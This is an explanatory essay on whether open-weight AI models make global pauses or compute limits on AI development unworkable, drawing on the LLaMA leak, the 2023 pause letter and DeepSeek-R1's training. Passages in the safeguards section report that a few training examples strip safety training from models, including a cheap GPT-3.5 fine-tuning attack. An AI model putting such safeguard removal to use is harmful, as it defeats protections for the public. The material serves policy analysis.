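# Open weights and the feasibility of global limits on AI development

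## What open weights are and how AI development could be limited

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights, the numbers it learns in training, are available for anyone to download. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba publish models this way, while Anthropic and others keep their weights on their own servers and let customers use the models over the internet. Since 2023, researchers, politicians and some heads of AI companies have called for limits on AI development that would bind every major country, from licences for the largest projects to a complete halt. Open weights complicate such limits because governments can inspect data centres and order companies to stop work, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. People disagree about whether this makes a global limit unworkable or only harder to design, and the answer depends a good deal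 on how developers make and run models.

### Weights, open and closed

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. During training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The trained weights contain what the model has learned, and anyone who has them needs only software and chips to run it.

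The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest official account of what changes when a developer publishes a model's weights. More than 100 independent experts worked on it, including nominees of over 30 countries and of bodies such as the UN and the EU. The report describes a scale of access that starts with models outsiders cannot use at all. Next are models that people use through an app or a programming interface, some of which customers can adjust for their own purposes. All of these models are closed, because the developer keeps the weights. Models with downloadable weights are more open, and the most open models also have public training data and code. Only this last group is open source in the usual sense. Meta's Llama models, for example, do not qualify, because they come with a restrictive licence and without the training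 code.

The weights are enough to run a model and adapt it, so the missing data and code matter less to anyone trying to limit AI. Licences do not help much either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly forbade.

### What a developer gives up

A developer that hosts its own model can control its use in many ways. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to risk, lists most of them: the developer can monitor how people use the model, cap the number of requests, cut off an abusive customer, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. Governments can use the same controls through the developer. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. According to the Australian Institute of International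 Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone. No equivalent remedy exists for a downloaded copy. Its new owner can retrain it, compress it to run on cheaper machines, build it into an autonomous agent and pass it on, all without the developer's knowledge.

Publishing a model's weights also lets users remove its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a little more training undoes this. The UK AI Security Institute found that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough, as Gomes (2026) reports in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, count thousands of versions with the safeguards deliberately removed on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Safeguards on closed models can be removed too. Gomes cites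 a 2024 experiment in which researchers broke the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents, through the company's own fine-tuning service. But OpenAI could close that service or screen its customers, while a developer that has published its weights can't control who retrains them.

Bengio and colleagues report, however, that filtering dangerous material out of the training data resists later tampering about ten times better than defences added afterwards, though it may reduce some useful abilities. OpenAI tried this kind of precaution on gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight release, and reported that even versions it had deliberately retrained for harm stayed below its threshold for high capability. Developers can therefore make an open model safer by leaving dangerous material out of its training data, but they cannot rely on it to refuse harmful requests.

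All of this matters more because publishing weights is irreversible, as Bengio and colleagues bluntly state. Hugging Face or GitHub can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but a determined person will find a copy that somebody has stored or posted elsewhere. The developer also cannot repair a flaw in copies it does not control. Even supporters of openness accept this. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, says that releasing weights gives others a "permanent ability" to alter a model, but it also describes open release as a lasting and positive feature of the field. The experts found no compelling evidence at that time that any major company had released an open model it clearly should not have.

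Developers keep publishing model weights because of the benefits. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so downloaded models are the only ones most countries can adapt, for instance to a minority language. Hospitals and firms can run them without sending private data abroad, and outside researchers can study their inner workings and find their faults. Many governments would refuse a global limit that ended these benefits.

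### Where the compute goes

Most proposals for limiting AI target compute, the chips and computing work used to train or run a model. Engineers measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it performs (FLOP), and a stock of chips by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same computing power (H100-equivalents). How much a limit on compute can achieve depends on which stage of a model's development or use it covers.

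Pre-training comes first and costs the most. Developers feed the network enormous amounts of text, images and other data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP).

Post-training is any further training of an existing model. It includes fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on examples of a particular task, and reinforcement learning, in which they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. Bengio and colleagues rate post-training as moderately demanding in compute and heavy in labour, but the requirements vary widely, and hobbyists can use the least demanding methods. One cheap method is distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. Researchers have used it to produce highly capable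 models with as few as 1,000 examples generated by leading models.

Inference is running the finished model to get outputs. The computing power it requires depends on the model and the number of users. Free tools now let people run small, compressed open models on home computers, where cloud providers can't see them. A very large model, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, is of little use to somebody without the chips to run it.

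Pre-training is by far the easiest stage to observe and the most expensive, but anyone who downloads open weights can skip it and start at post-training. Two trends make it even harder to regulate AI through compute. Earlier gains in capability came largely from bigger training runs, but since early 2025 a growing share has come from post-training and from extra compute during inference. Better algorithms also reduce, over time, the compute needed at every stage to reach a given capability.

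### The kinds of limit on offer

Proposals to limit AI development differ in what they would forbid. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) groups the powers an authority might need by whether they restrict training, post-training or inference. All three researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California organisation that favours a halt.

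- A pause is an agreed or imposed halt to training more capable models; "pacing" means slowing that work down. MIRI's own draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would hold development back until it can go ahead safely. A cruder variant would stop the production of new AI chips.
- A cap on training compute leaves developers free below a compute threshold, an amount of training FLOP or a number of chips, and forbids them to go above it. Draft treaties mostly take this form.
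- Licensing lets projects above a threshold go ahead with official permission. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Miotti and colleagues, combines licences with a treaty to prevent superintelligence for two decades. The EU's 10^25 FLOP line is a milder relative, which brings extra duties but requires no licence.
- Limits on research would ban particular lines of work on algorithms, and might involve keeping track of leading researchers. The reason is that a fixed compute cap permits better and better models for as long as methods improve.
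- Limits on release would keep the weights of high-risk models from the public, by law or by international norm, usually alongside better security against theft. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a national-security plan, calls it irresponsible to release the weights of models capable of creating weapons of mass destruction, but supports case-by-case decisions on the rest.

Whichever limit the parties choose, they need verification, a way to check that the others comply. They also need a long enough response window, the time a country has to act after a rival secretly breaks the agreement. Compute is well suited to verification because chips are physical and can be counted. Weights are poorly suited to it because they are files, and examining one copy doesn't show how many others exist.

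### The claim that openness defeats a pause

The first of the two claims this inquiry tests is that open release makes the spread of capability irreversible and a pause unenforceable. Barnett and colleagues accept a conditional version of this claim. They compare five plans for a halt and conclude that most must restrict open release, because "proliferation could make control of models impossible". They see this as a reason to act early, while sceptics draw the opposite conclusion from the same premise. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion piece in the Free Beacon, declares supporters of a pause "already too late", since hackers can build on open models and Chinese hackers have already used a program built this way against Taiwanese government websites. This is a fair point about hacking but a weaker argument against a pause, because a pause is meant to stop the training of more capable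 models, and attacks with existing models do not bring those closer.

The claim is easier to judge as four smaller questions.

Nobody can recall a released model, for the reasons above, so its capabilities remain available to everyone. Bengio and colleagues estimated that at the end of 2025 the best released models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. This could still be compatible with a pause in which developers agree not to go beyond the frontier, meaning the most capable models in existence at the time.

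A pause could fail if people with modest resources can push a released model past the level at which the agreement froze development. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate on Now* (2026) reports findings that a small compute budget is enough to improve open models and adapt them for harmful uses in biology and hacking. These findings concern particular dangerous skills and do not settle whether small groups could advance general capability. A released model good enough to do AI research would be a bigger problem. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) treats the spread of such systems as a threat to any ban on research, because their owners could automate the forbidden work.

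Inspectors have little chance of detecting an open-weight model running on a home computer. Barnett and colleagues rate the monitoring of consumer machines as low in technological readiness, their label for measures that lack even a working prototype. Running a large model for many users, or many copies of one at once, still takes a data centre, which inspectors are much more likely to find.

Governments could technically stop new open-weight releases. Limits on open release get the top grade for readiness in the same assessment, which measures technology and leaves politics aside. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations adds, in the Council's *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, that training needs chip clusters that are "massive, visible, and regulatable". But he thinks a slowdown needs both Washington and Beijing, and he expects China,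 on its current course, to publish the weights of a model with formidable hacking ability before long. Each release of that kind raises the level of capability available to everyone.

### The claim that closed models would spread anyway

The second claim is that keeping weights private achieves little, because others can obtain the capability through theft and distillation anyway. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives the most careful version, arguing that withholding a model delays only those who have no other route to something comparable. A state agency or a rich competitor can steal weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign release, while a hospital's security team usually cannot.

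If an actor finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ per year, the chance of having one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt), and the average wait is 1/λ. Commey's baseline gives sophisticated adversaries a rate of 0.95 and ordinary defenders 0.70, or average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year of withholding, 61% of the adversaries would have a substitute, against 50% of the defenders, so publishing at the outset would have helped the defenders more. These rates are assumptions that nobody has measured. Commey also says the result does not make release the better policy, because casual criminals, who have no other route, gain the most from publication, and the harm from an irreversible release may outweigh everything else. Each of the four release policies in the model, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted weights, comes out best under some assumptions.

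The argument is about one company's decision, and it changes when the decision is global. In the model, an actor's rate is the sum of the rates of all its routes, including independent development, foreign releases, theft and distillation. A working international agreement would close the first two. If they made up half of the adversaries' rate, closing them would double the average wait to about 2.1 years. The model also assumes that the rates stay constant and that no common shock affects everyone at once, but a treaty would be such a shock. Gomes uses a similar argument against one country acting alone, and "it would spread anyway" is a much stronger objection to unilateral limits than to a limit that binds all the main developers.

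Theft and distillation would remain. Theft only copies an existing model, and Bengio and colleagues note that distillation cannot directly push past the best existing models because it needs one of them as a teacher. During a pause, theft and distillation would increase the number of groups holding a frontier model, and the danger would again lie in what those groups could do to improve it. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case of theft, though Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023.

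## The 2023 pause letter and the LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023. It published the code but gave the weights only to applicants it approved case by case, from academia, government, civil society and industrial research. The licence ruled out commercial use. About a week after the announcement, somebody posted the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, as a torrent, which lets users share a file directly with one another, with no central server to shut down. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Less than four weeks after the leak, more than a thousand people signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development.

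Meta could do little about the leak. It sent a takedown request to GitHub, where a user had posted the model, and that user's page went offline. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, cautioned people against uploading the weights. Neither step removed the copies already on people's machines. Meta's spokesperson conceded to Vice that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but defended the policy as a balance of responsibility and openness. Fortune (2023) reported that the company would continue its open research.

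Nothing in these accounts suggests a break-in at Meta. The company had sent the files to outsiders on conditions, and one recipient ignoring them was probably enough to cause the leak. The leak is therefore good evidence that restricted release can fail, but weaker evidence about weights that a company never shares, because a thief would first have to get into the company's systems.

### What people built on LLaMA

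LLaMA was good but well short of the frontier. The Decoder said it matched GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on benchmarks and sometimes beat it. It came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights, and Meta had not yet trained it to follow instructions or hold a conversation.

On 13 March a Stanford group showed how cheaply others could add that step. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) gave text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 generation, 175 instructions and answers written by people as examples and prompted it to write more. This produced 52,000 examples for less than $500 in fees. They then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on these for three hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips, which cost less than $100. In a blind comparison with text-davinci-003, the new model won 90 times and lost 89.

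That result is weaker than it looks, because the judges were the five student authors and the test instructions were mostly everyday requests such as emails and social media posts. The group also reported that Alpaca often made things up. For instance, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, though the city has not been the capital since 1974. The experiment shows that a small model can quickly learn to answer in the style of a larger one, but not that it knows as much.

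The Stanford researchers thanked Meta for releasing LLaMA, and nothing in their account suggests that they used the leaked copy. They held back Alpaca's weights while they asked Meta for guidance. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted the irony that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers kept to Meta's rules. But holding back the weights achieved little once the group had published its training recipe, which anyone with the leaked LLaMA could follow. The group itself acknowledged that also releasing the weights would add minimal risk. Taori and colleagues later closed their public demo, partly because their content filters were inadequate, but they could not withdraw the recipe.

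Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI and an early advocate of halting AI development, saw the low price and the source of the training data as a threat to companies like OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem*. Somebody at Google agreed. In May 2023 Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, published an internal memo by an unnamed Google researcher, who argued that open developers were overtaking both companies. The memo includes a timeline of what people did in the weeks after the leak:

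- On 12 March a developer got LLaMA running on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobbyist computer, though too slowly to be practical.
- Around the time of Alpaca's release, the developer Eric Wang reproduced its fine-tuning within hours on a single gaming graphics card. He used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of adjustments and leaves the original weights alone. People could share the adjustments without sharing Meta's model.
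- On 18 March another developer ran LLaMA on a MacBook at a usable speed, by storing each weight in only four bits.
- Later that month a group from several universities trained Vicuna for $300 on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, which got round OpenAI's restrictions on its programming interface.
- On 28 March the chip company Cerebras published models of GPT-3's design that it had trained from scratch, so open developers no longer depended on LLaMA.
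- On 3 April a Berkeley group launched Koala, which cost $100 to train. Human judges preferred it to ChatGPT, or had no preference, more than half the time.

The researcher was mainly concerned about business, and argued that nobody would pay for a restricted model when a free one was nearly as good, and that the control Google and OpenAI thought they had over the use of their models was "a fiction". The memo ends with advice to publish the weights of some small Google models. Patel and Ahmad disagreed with it, as did Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

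The researcher argued in the memo that large models have no lasting advantage, because cheap improvements to small ones accumulate faster. If that were right, a limit on large training runs would miss most of the progress. The memo's timeline is poor evidence for this, because almost every project on it started from weights that Meta had paid to train or learned from ChatGPT's outputs. The projects were also compared with ChatGPT and Google's Bard rather than with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in mid-March. They show people catching up cheaply with existing models. The shift towards post-training since 2025 gives the memo some support, although the post-training that advances the frontier costs far more than $100.

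### A letter to a handful of companies

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, dated its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), 22 March 2023. The letter became public a week later with more than 1,100 signatories, by Fortune's count, and had over 27,000 by early May. It asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies would not act quickly. No major laboratory paused.

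Two days later, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) answered objections in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It said the call concerned only the very small pool of actors able to train such models. It suggested using total training compute as a proxy for a model's power, so that the pause could apply to runs above some threshold. It also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up.

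Weights come up only once in the letter, in a list of things governments should build, which includes a watermarking system to help "track model leaks". The signatories made no request of developers who publish weights on purpose. One signatory was Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI had helped create the openly available image generator Stable Diffusion. He could sign without contradicting himself because the proposed pause covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4.

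In April, FLI's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) cited LLaMA as proof that leaks are a real danger and noted that Meta had still not found out who was responsible. FLI proposed requiring developers to watermark their models, either by hiding identifying information in the weights or by training the model to respond in a distinctive way to particular inputs. A developer could then take legal action against whoever passed a copy on. This might well deter approved recipients from leaking a model, but it would not recover leaked copies, and the Google researcher thought it impractical to prosecute individuals. Watermarks are also irrelevant when the developer itself publishes the model.

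The same brief proposes a much stronger measure, making access to large amounts of compute conditional on a risk assessment. Cloud companies would check their customers, and software built into chips would alert regulators to large unauthorised training runs. FLI expected training the most powerful systems to remain too expensive for all but the richest developers, and on that assumption its position was coherent. LLaMA was below the pause threshold, nothing on the memo's timeline exceeded it, and a pause on larger runs could have taken effect even with the leaked files still on thousands of hard drives.

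### Would a pause backfire?

The fullest debate about a pause took place that September on the Effective Altruism Forum, where researchers, forecasters and activists argued for a week. According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog that summarised the debate, all the participants thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause was and whether it would help. They roughly agreed that a successful pause would ban models above some level, such as GPT-4's training compute, and leave smaller models alone or put them under a regulator.

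In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued against a pause. Her first argument is about alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Researchers learn by trying a method, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it, and a pause would limit them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought they could already align fairly well. She pointed out that alignment research had achieved little before it had capable models to study.

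Her second argument is that a pause would lead to a sudden jump in capability. Most pause proposals would stop large training runs while chips went on improving. Chip performance per dollar doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, AI hardware would be at least 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty, and developers could use all of that extra speed at once when the pause ended. This would leave less time to notice and fix mistakes than gradual progress would. Existing models would also improve during the pause, because they perform better when they can generate many ideas, compare them and check their own work, and faster chips make this cheaper.

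Her third argument is about diffusion. Belrose thought a truly international pause very unlikely, since any country that stayed out, or cheated, could gain enormous economic and military benefits. She therefore asked what would happen if only some countries paused, and predicted that:

- illegal laboratories would appear in the pausing countries and rent computers abroad;
- the least cautious researchers would move to laboratories based elsewhere, perhaps without leaving home;
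- legal laboratories would exploit loopholes, for example with models that have fewer weights than GPT-4 but use them more efficiently;
- enforcement would get harder every year as hardware became cheaper and smaller;
- progress elsewhere would set a deadline for lifting the pause, probably in a rush.

She also opposed a global pause, but for a different reason. She feared that a world authority strong enough to enforce one could turn into a permanent tyranny.

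Her argument doesn't rely on released weights, though they would strengthen it. An illegal laboratory that could download a good model would not need to start from nothing. Her point about faster chips also applies more strongly to released models. A government can order a company to limit how much computing its hosted model uses for each answer, but it can't give that order to everyone who has a copy of a released model.

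In a comment on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, one pause advocate said Belrose had attacked a straw man by assuming a temporary pause in some countries, when the plan was a stopgap until stronger international regulation arrived. Belrose answered that she could not see the difference. She was right about the period before the regulation arrives, because outsiders would behave the same way whatever the purpose of the pause. But the difference matters when the pause ends, because a stopgap followed by international rules need not release ten years of hardware progress all at once.

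Another reply accepted that everything depended on whether other countries would join, but rejected her claim that advocates of a pause bear the burden of proof. The commenter argued that most technologies carry practically no risk of catastrophe, so anyone who thinks AI does should not treat it like the rest. Others compared large data centres with nuclear material and chemical weapons, which governments manage to control without a world dictatorship. The comparison is reasonable for data centres but much less so for files of model weights.

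The length of the pause matters more in this dispute than either side allowed. At Belrose's rate of hardware progress, six months gives a gain of about 15%, which is too small to create much of an overhang. Her argument is therefore a weak objection to the letter's six-month pause but a strong one to a ten-year pause. Some of her critics were defending pauses much longer than FLI's. A participant who shared her worry added that limiting only the largest runs would let research on algorithms continue almost as before, which would produce most of the same jump and help new companies catch up with the leaders.

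### Open models pass GPT-4

Open-weight models caught up with GPT-4 in a little over a year. In July 2024 Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B and reported that its quality was comparable to GPT-4's. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed with DeepSeek-V3 in December. By the end of 2025 the best open-weight models were well beyond GPT-4.

FLI was therefore right that others could not catch up in six months. They could have caught up during a two-year pause, at least if it had applied only to the leading American companies.

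Meta reached GPT-4's level by training Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, not by making cheap improvements to the leaked LLaMA. That is more compute than outsiders estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4, so a compute threshold set at GPT-4's level would have covered the model. The same threshold would have missed DeepSeek-V3, because DeepSeek used several times less compute. In March 2023, "more powerful than GPT-4" and "trained with more compute than GPT-4" meant nearly the same thing, and FLI treated them as interchangeable. By the end of 2024, they no longer were. A regulator who kept the 2023 threshold would have permitted models more capable than GPT-4, and their developers could have published them.

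### Open weights in later calls for a halt

FLI's position changed as open models improved. In its June 2024 recommendations to the US Senate, the Future of Life Institute (2024) asked for thorough testing of advanced open-weight systems in secure environments. It also wanted developers to take all reasonable measures to prevent retraining for illegal purposes, and to be liable for harm if they did not. The recommendations stopped short of a ban, but a strict reading might come close to one because users can quickly remove a model's safeguards.

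*International Agreements on AI Safety*, a treaty proposal from March 2025, would require audits of the models, information security and governance of developers above a compute threshold. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause a project if the risks were unacceptable. Security audits are a sensible response to a leak like LLaMA's, but they don't help when a developer decides to publish the weights. In that case, the treaty would depend on the model auditors to object before the release.

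*Superintelligence Strategy* and the MIRI study by Barnett and colleagues, both from 2025, directly address the publication of weights, and both would restrict it for the most dangerous models. They deal with enforcement, and anyone working out how to enforce a halt has to decide early on what to do about published weights.

The short public statements do not mention open weights. FLI's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. It also leaves out chips, inspections and any other means of enforcement. Such omissions are normal in a text meant to collect as many signatures as possible, and a clause against open release would probably have put some signatories off. But people would still have the models they had downloaded before a prohibition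 began, and by October 2025 the models they had downloaded were far more capable than the LLaMA of 2023.

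## DeepSeek-R1 and the improvement of released weights

If every large training run had stopped on 1 January 2025, anyone could still have gone on working with DeepSeek-V3, whose weights DeepSeek had published the month before. On 20 January, DeepSeek showed how much such work could achieve by releasing DeepSeek-R1, which it had made from the same base model without pre-training a new one. R1 scored about as well as OpenAI's o1, then the leading reasoning model (a model that writes out its working at length before it answers).

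### How DeepSeek made R1

Pre-training produces a base model. DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion weights and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), but it needed post-training before it could work as an assistant. DeepSeek made V3 from it with the usual mixture of fine-tuning and some reinforcement learning, and made R1 with much more reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

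*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's technical report, describes this course in detail. It began with a trial version, R1-Zero, which learned without any solutions written by people. Each training step had four parts:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics and programming.
2. A program compared each answer with the known solution, or ran the code on test cases, and gave a reward for correct answers and for the required format.
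3. The algorithm compared each answer with the other answers to the same question. It computed an advantage, A = (r − m)/s, where r is the answer's reward, m is the group's average reward and s is its standard deviation.
4. The algorithm adjusted the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the model.

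If four of the 16 answers are right and a right answer earns 1, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, so the model learned from about 5.3 million of its own attempts. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer because it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, without being explicitly taught to.

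R1-Zero's working was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore went back to the base model, fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. It then fine-tuned the base model again on about 800,000 examples, mostly from this improved version, and finished with a round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and safety. The result was R1. DeepSeek ran V3 and R1 on the same tests:

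| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics (% solved) | 39.2 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming problems (% solved) | 36.2 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces, programming contests (rating) | 1,134 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science (% correct) | 59.1 | 71.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, bugs in real software (% fixed) | 42.0 | 49.2 |
| SimpleQA, obscure facts (% correct) | 24.9 | 30.1 |
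| IFEval, following precise instructions (% correct) | 86.1 | 83.3 |

The gains are very large in mathematics and contest programming, where a program can check the answer, and small or negative elsewhere. Reworded test questions could have reached the training data, and DeepSeek acknowledges that its filters would miss them. But R1 solved an average of 11.3 of the 15 problems on the 2025 AIME, which came out after its training, compared with 3.3 for V3 and 12.0 for o1.

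### What the added stage cost

DeepSeek reported that turning its base model, V3, into R1 took 147,000 chip hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At $2 an hour, this comes to $294,000. Training V3 took 2.788 million chip hours, or about $5.5 million, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models. The added stage used about 5% as many chip hours. DeepSeek ran it on 512 chips, and the two main reinforcement-learning runs took less than 12 days.

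These costs cover only the successful runs, not staff or failed experiments. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* adds that outside estimates for V3 go as high as several hundred million dollars. A lab following DeepSeek's published recipe would avoid many of the failed experiments but would still need people who can run reinforcement learning on a very large model.

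Compute in FLOP is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, which appeared before DeepSeek published its costs, estimated 3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3's pre-training and 6 × 10^23 for the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero. The estimate for R1-Zero must be too high. It assumed 65,536 answers per training step, but DeepSeek later reported 512. Also, at the chip speed Epoch AI used, R1-Zero's 101,000 chip hours allow at most 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, even if no chip was idle.

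A compute limit of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's figure, would have permitted both V3 and R1. A limit of 10^24 on each run would have prevented V3, but it would not have prevented anyone from making R1 once V3's weights were public.

### Teaching other models with R1's answers

DeepSeek also used R1 to improve models that other companies had published. It fine-tuned six of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights, on the 800,000 examples from R1's training, going through the data two or three times. Fine-tuning the Qwen model with 32 billion weights comes to roughly 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of what V3's pre-training needed.

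That model solved 72.6% of the AIME 2024 problems, close to R1's 79.8%. Even the smallest solved 28.9%, three times as many as GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model of May 2024. But the improvement was uneven, and the smallest model got only 33.8% on GPQA's science questions, far below GPT-4o's 49.9%. In programming, it solved fewer LiveCodeBench problems than GPT-4o (16.9% against 32.9%) but had a higher Codeforces rating (954 against 759).

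DeepSeek then tested whether a small model could do as well without R1's answers. It gave a 32-billion-weight Qwen base model more than 10,000 steps of the reinforcement learning that had worked for R1-Zero, and the model reached only 47.0% on AIME. Learning from R1's answers took less computation and worked better, because R1 had already found reasoning methods that worked. So when one developer releases a strong reasoning model, everyone with an older open model can use it to improve theirs.

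Distillation needs a better model as its teacher, but DeepSeek had only fine-tuned these six models and expected that reinforcement learning could substantially improve them further. A student model could therefore reach its teacher's level with little compute and then go on learning from its own attempts.

### Better software, more computing and merged models

Other improvements do not change the weights. A language model by itself only produces text. Agent software gives it tools, such as web search or a program that runs code. When the model writes a request for a tool, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the task is finished.

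A model's performance can depend considerably on the agent software it runs in. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from Cursor, an American company that makes an AI code editor, compares other companies' models' scores in Cursor's agent software with the scores their developers reported. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 66.5% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, compared with the 75.1% OpenAI reported. Some of the gap arose because OpenAI's safety filters refused five of the tasks in Cursor's run. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, scored 65.1% on SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of fixing software bugs, compared with the 73.0% Moonshot reported. Better agent software can therefore improve a model's results without retraining.

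Users can also use more compute on each question. The simplest way is majority voting, in which the model answers the same question many times and the software picks the most common answer. With 64 attempts per question, R1's AIME score rose from 79.8% to 86.7%. The Qwen model with 7 billion weights that had learned from R1's answers gained far more, rising from 55.5% to 83.3%, which is higher than R1's score with one attempt. GPT-4o rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%, because it rarely found the right answer. Voting works only for questions with a single short answer, and 64 attempts take 64 times as much compute as one.

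Finally, developers can merge models. One method that takes little compute is to average the weights of several models that started from the same base. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the KwaiKAT team at the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes a more demanding method. The team trained five specialist models separately, in software engineering, web development, command-line work, web search and general tasks. It then combined them by on-policy distillation, in which a single model attempts the tasks itself and learns to match what the relevant specialist would have written at each point. The combined model scored 79.6% on SWE-bench Verified, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 80.8%. That benchmark overstates many models' abilities, and OpenAI stopped reporting results on it after finding that frontier models could reproduce the solutions from memory. Still, merging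 lets several teams work on the same open model in parallel and pool their results, which would be useful to a community that couldn't train a larger model.

### Measuring the gains in training compute

If governments limit training compute, they need to know how much of it these methods can replace. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common measure, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to raise a model's score on a task as much as the enhancement does. With a fivefold gain, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would perform on that task like an unenhanced model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

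Davidson and colleagues reviewed five kinds of enhancement: tools, better prompts, agent software, choosing the best of several answers, and generating extra training data. Most improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Any fine-tuning involved typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They concluded that governing such enhancements might be difficult because many people could develop them.

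The study included no new experiments, and each gain applies to particular tasks, so the figures can't be multiplied together or treated as increases in general ability. The measure also depends on how quickly scores rise with compute. If more pre-training hardly improves a model's score on some test, a modest enhancement will look equivalent to a huge training run. The measure therefore works poorly for R1, because V3 probably could not have reached 79.8% on AIME with any affordable amount of ordinary pre-training. The study is still useful for showing the scale of the problem. R1's added stage cost more, relative to its base model, than the fine-tuning the study surveyed.

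### Cursor's models built on Kimi

Commercial developers now also build on other companies' open weights. In March 2026, Cursor launched Composer 2, a programming model, without disclosing that it was based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), the base came to light only after Moonshot employees looked into the model, and one of Cursor's founders then called the omission a mistake. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a message, quoted by Willison (2026), that described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership.

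Cursor first continued Kimi's pre-training on a large collection of mostly code, then applied reinforcement learning on tasks that closely resemble its customers' work. In its own agent software, the scores were:

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
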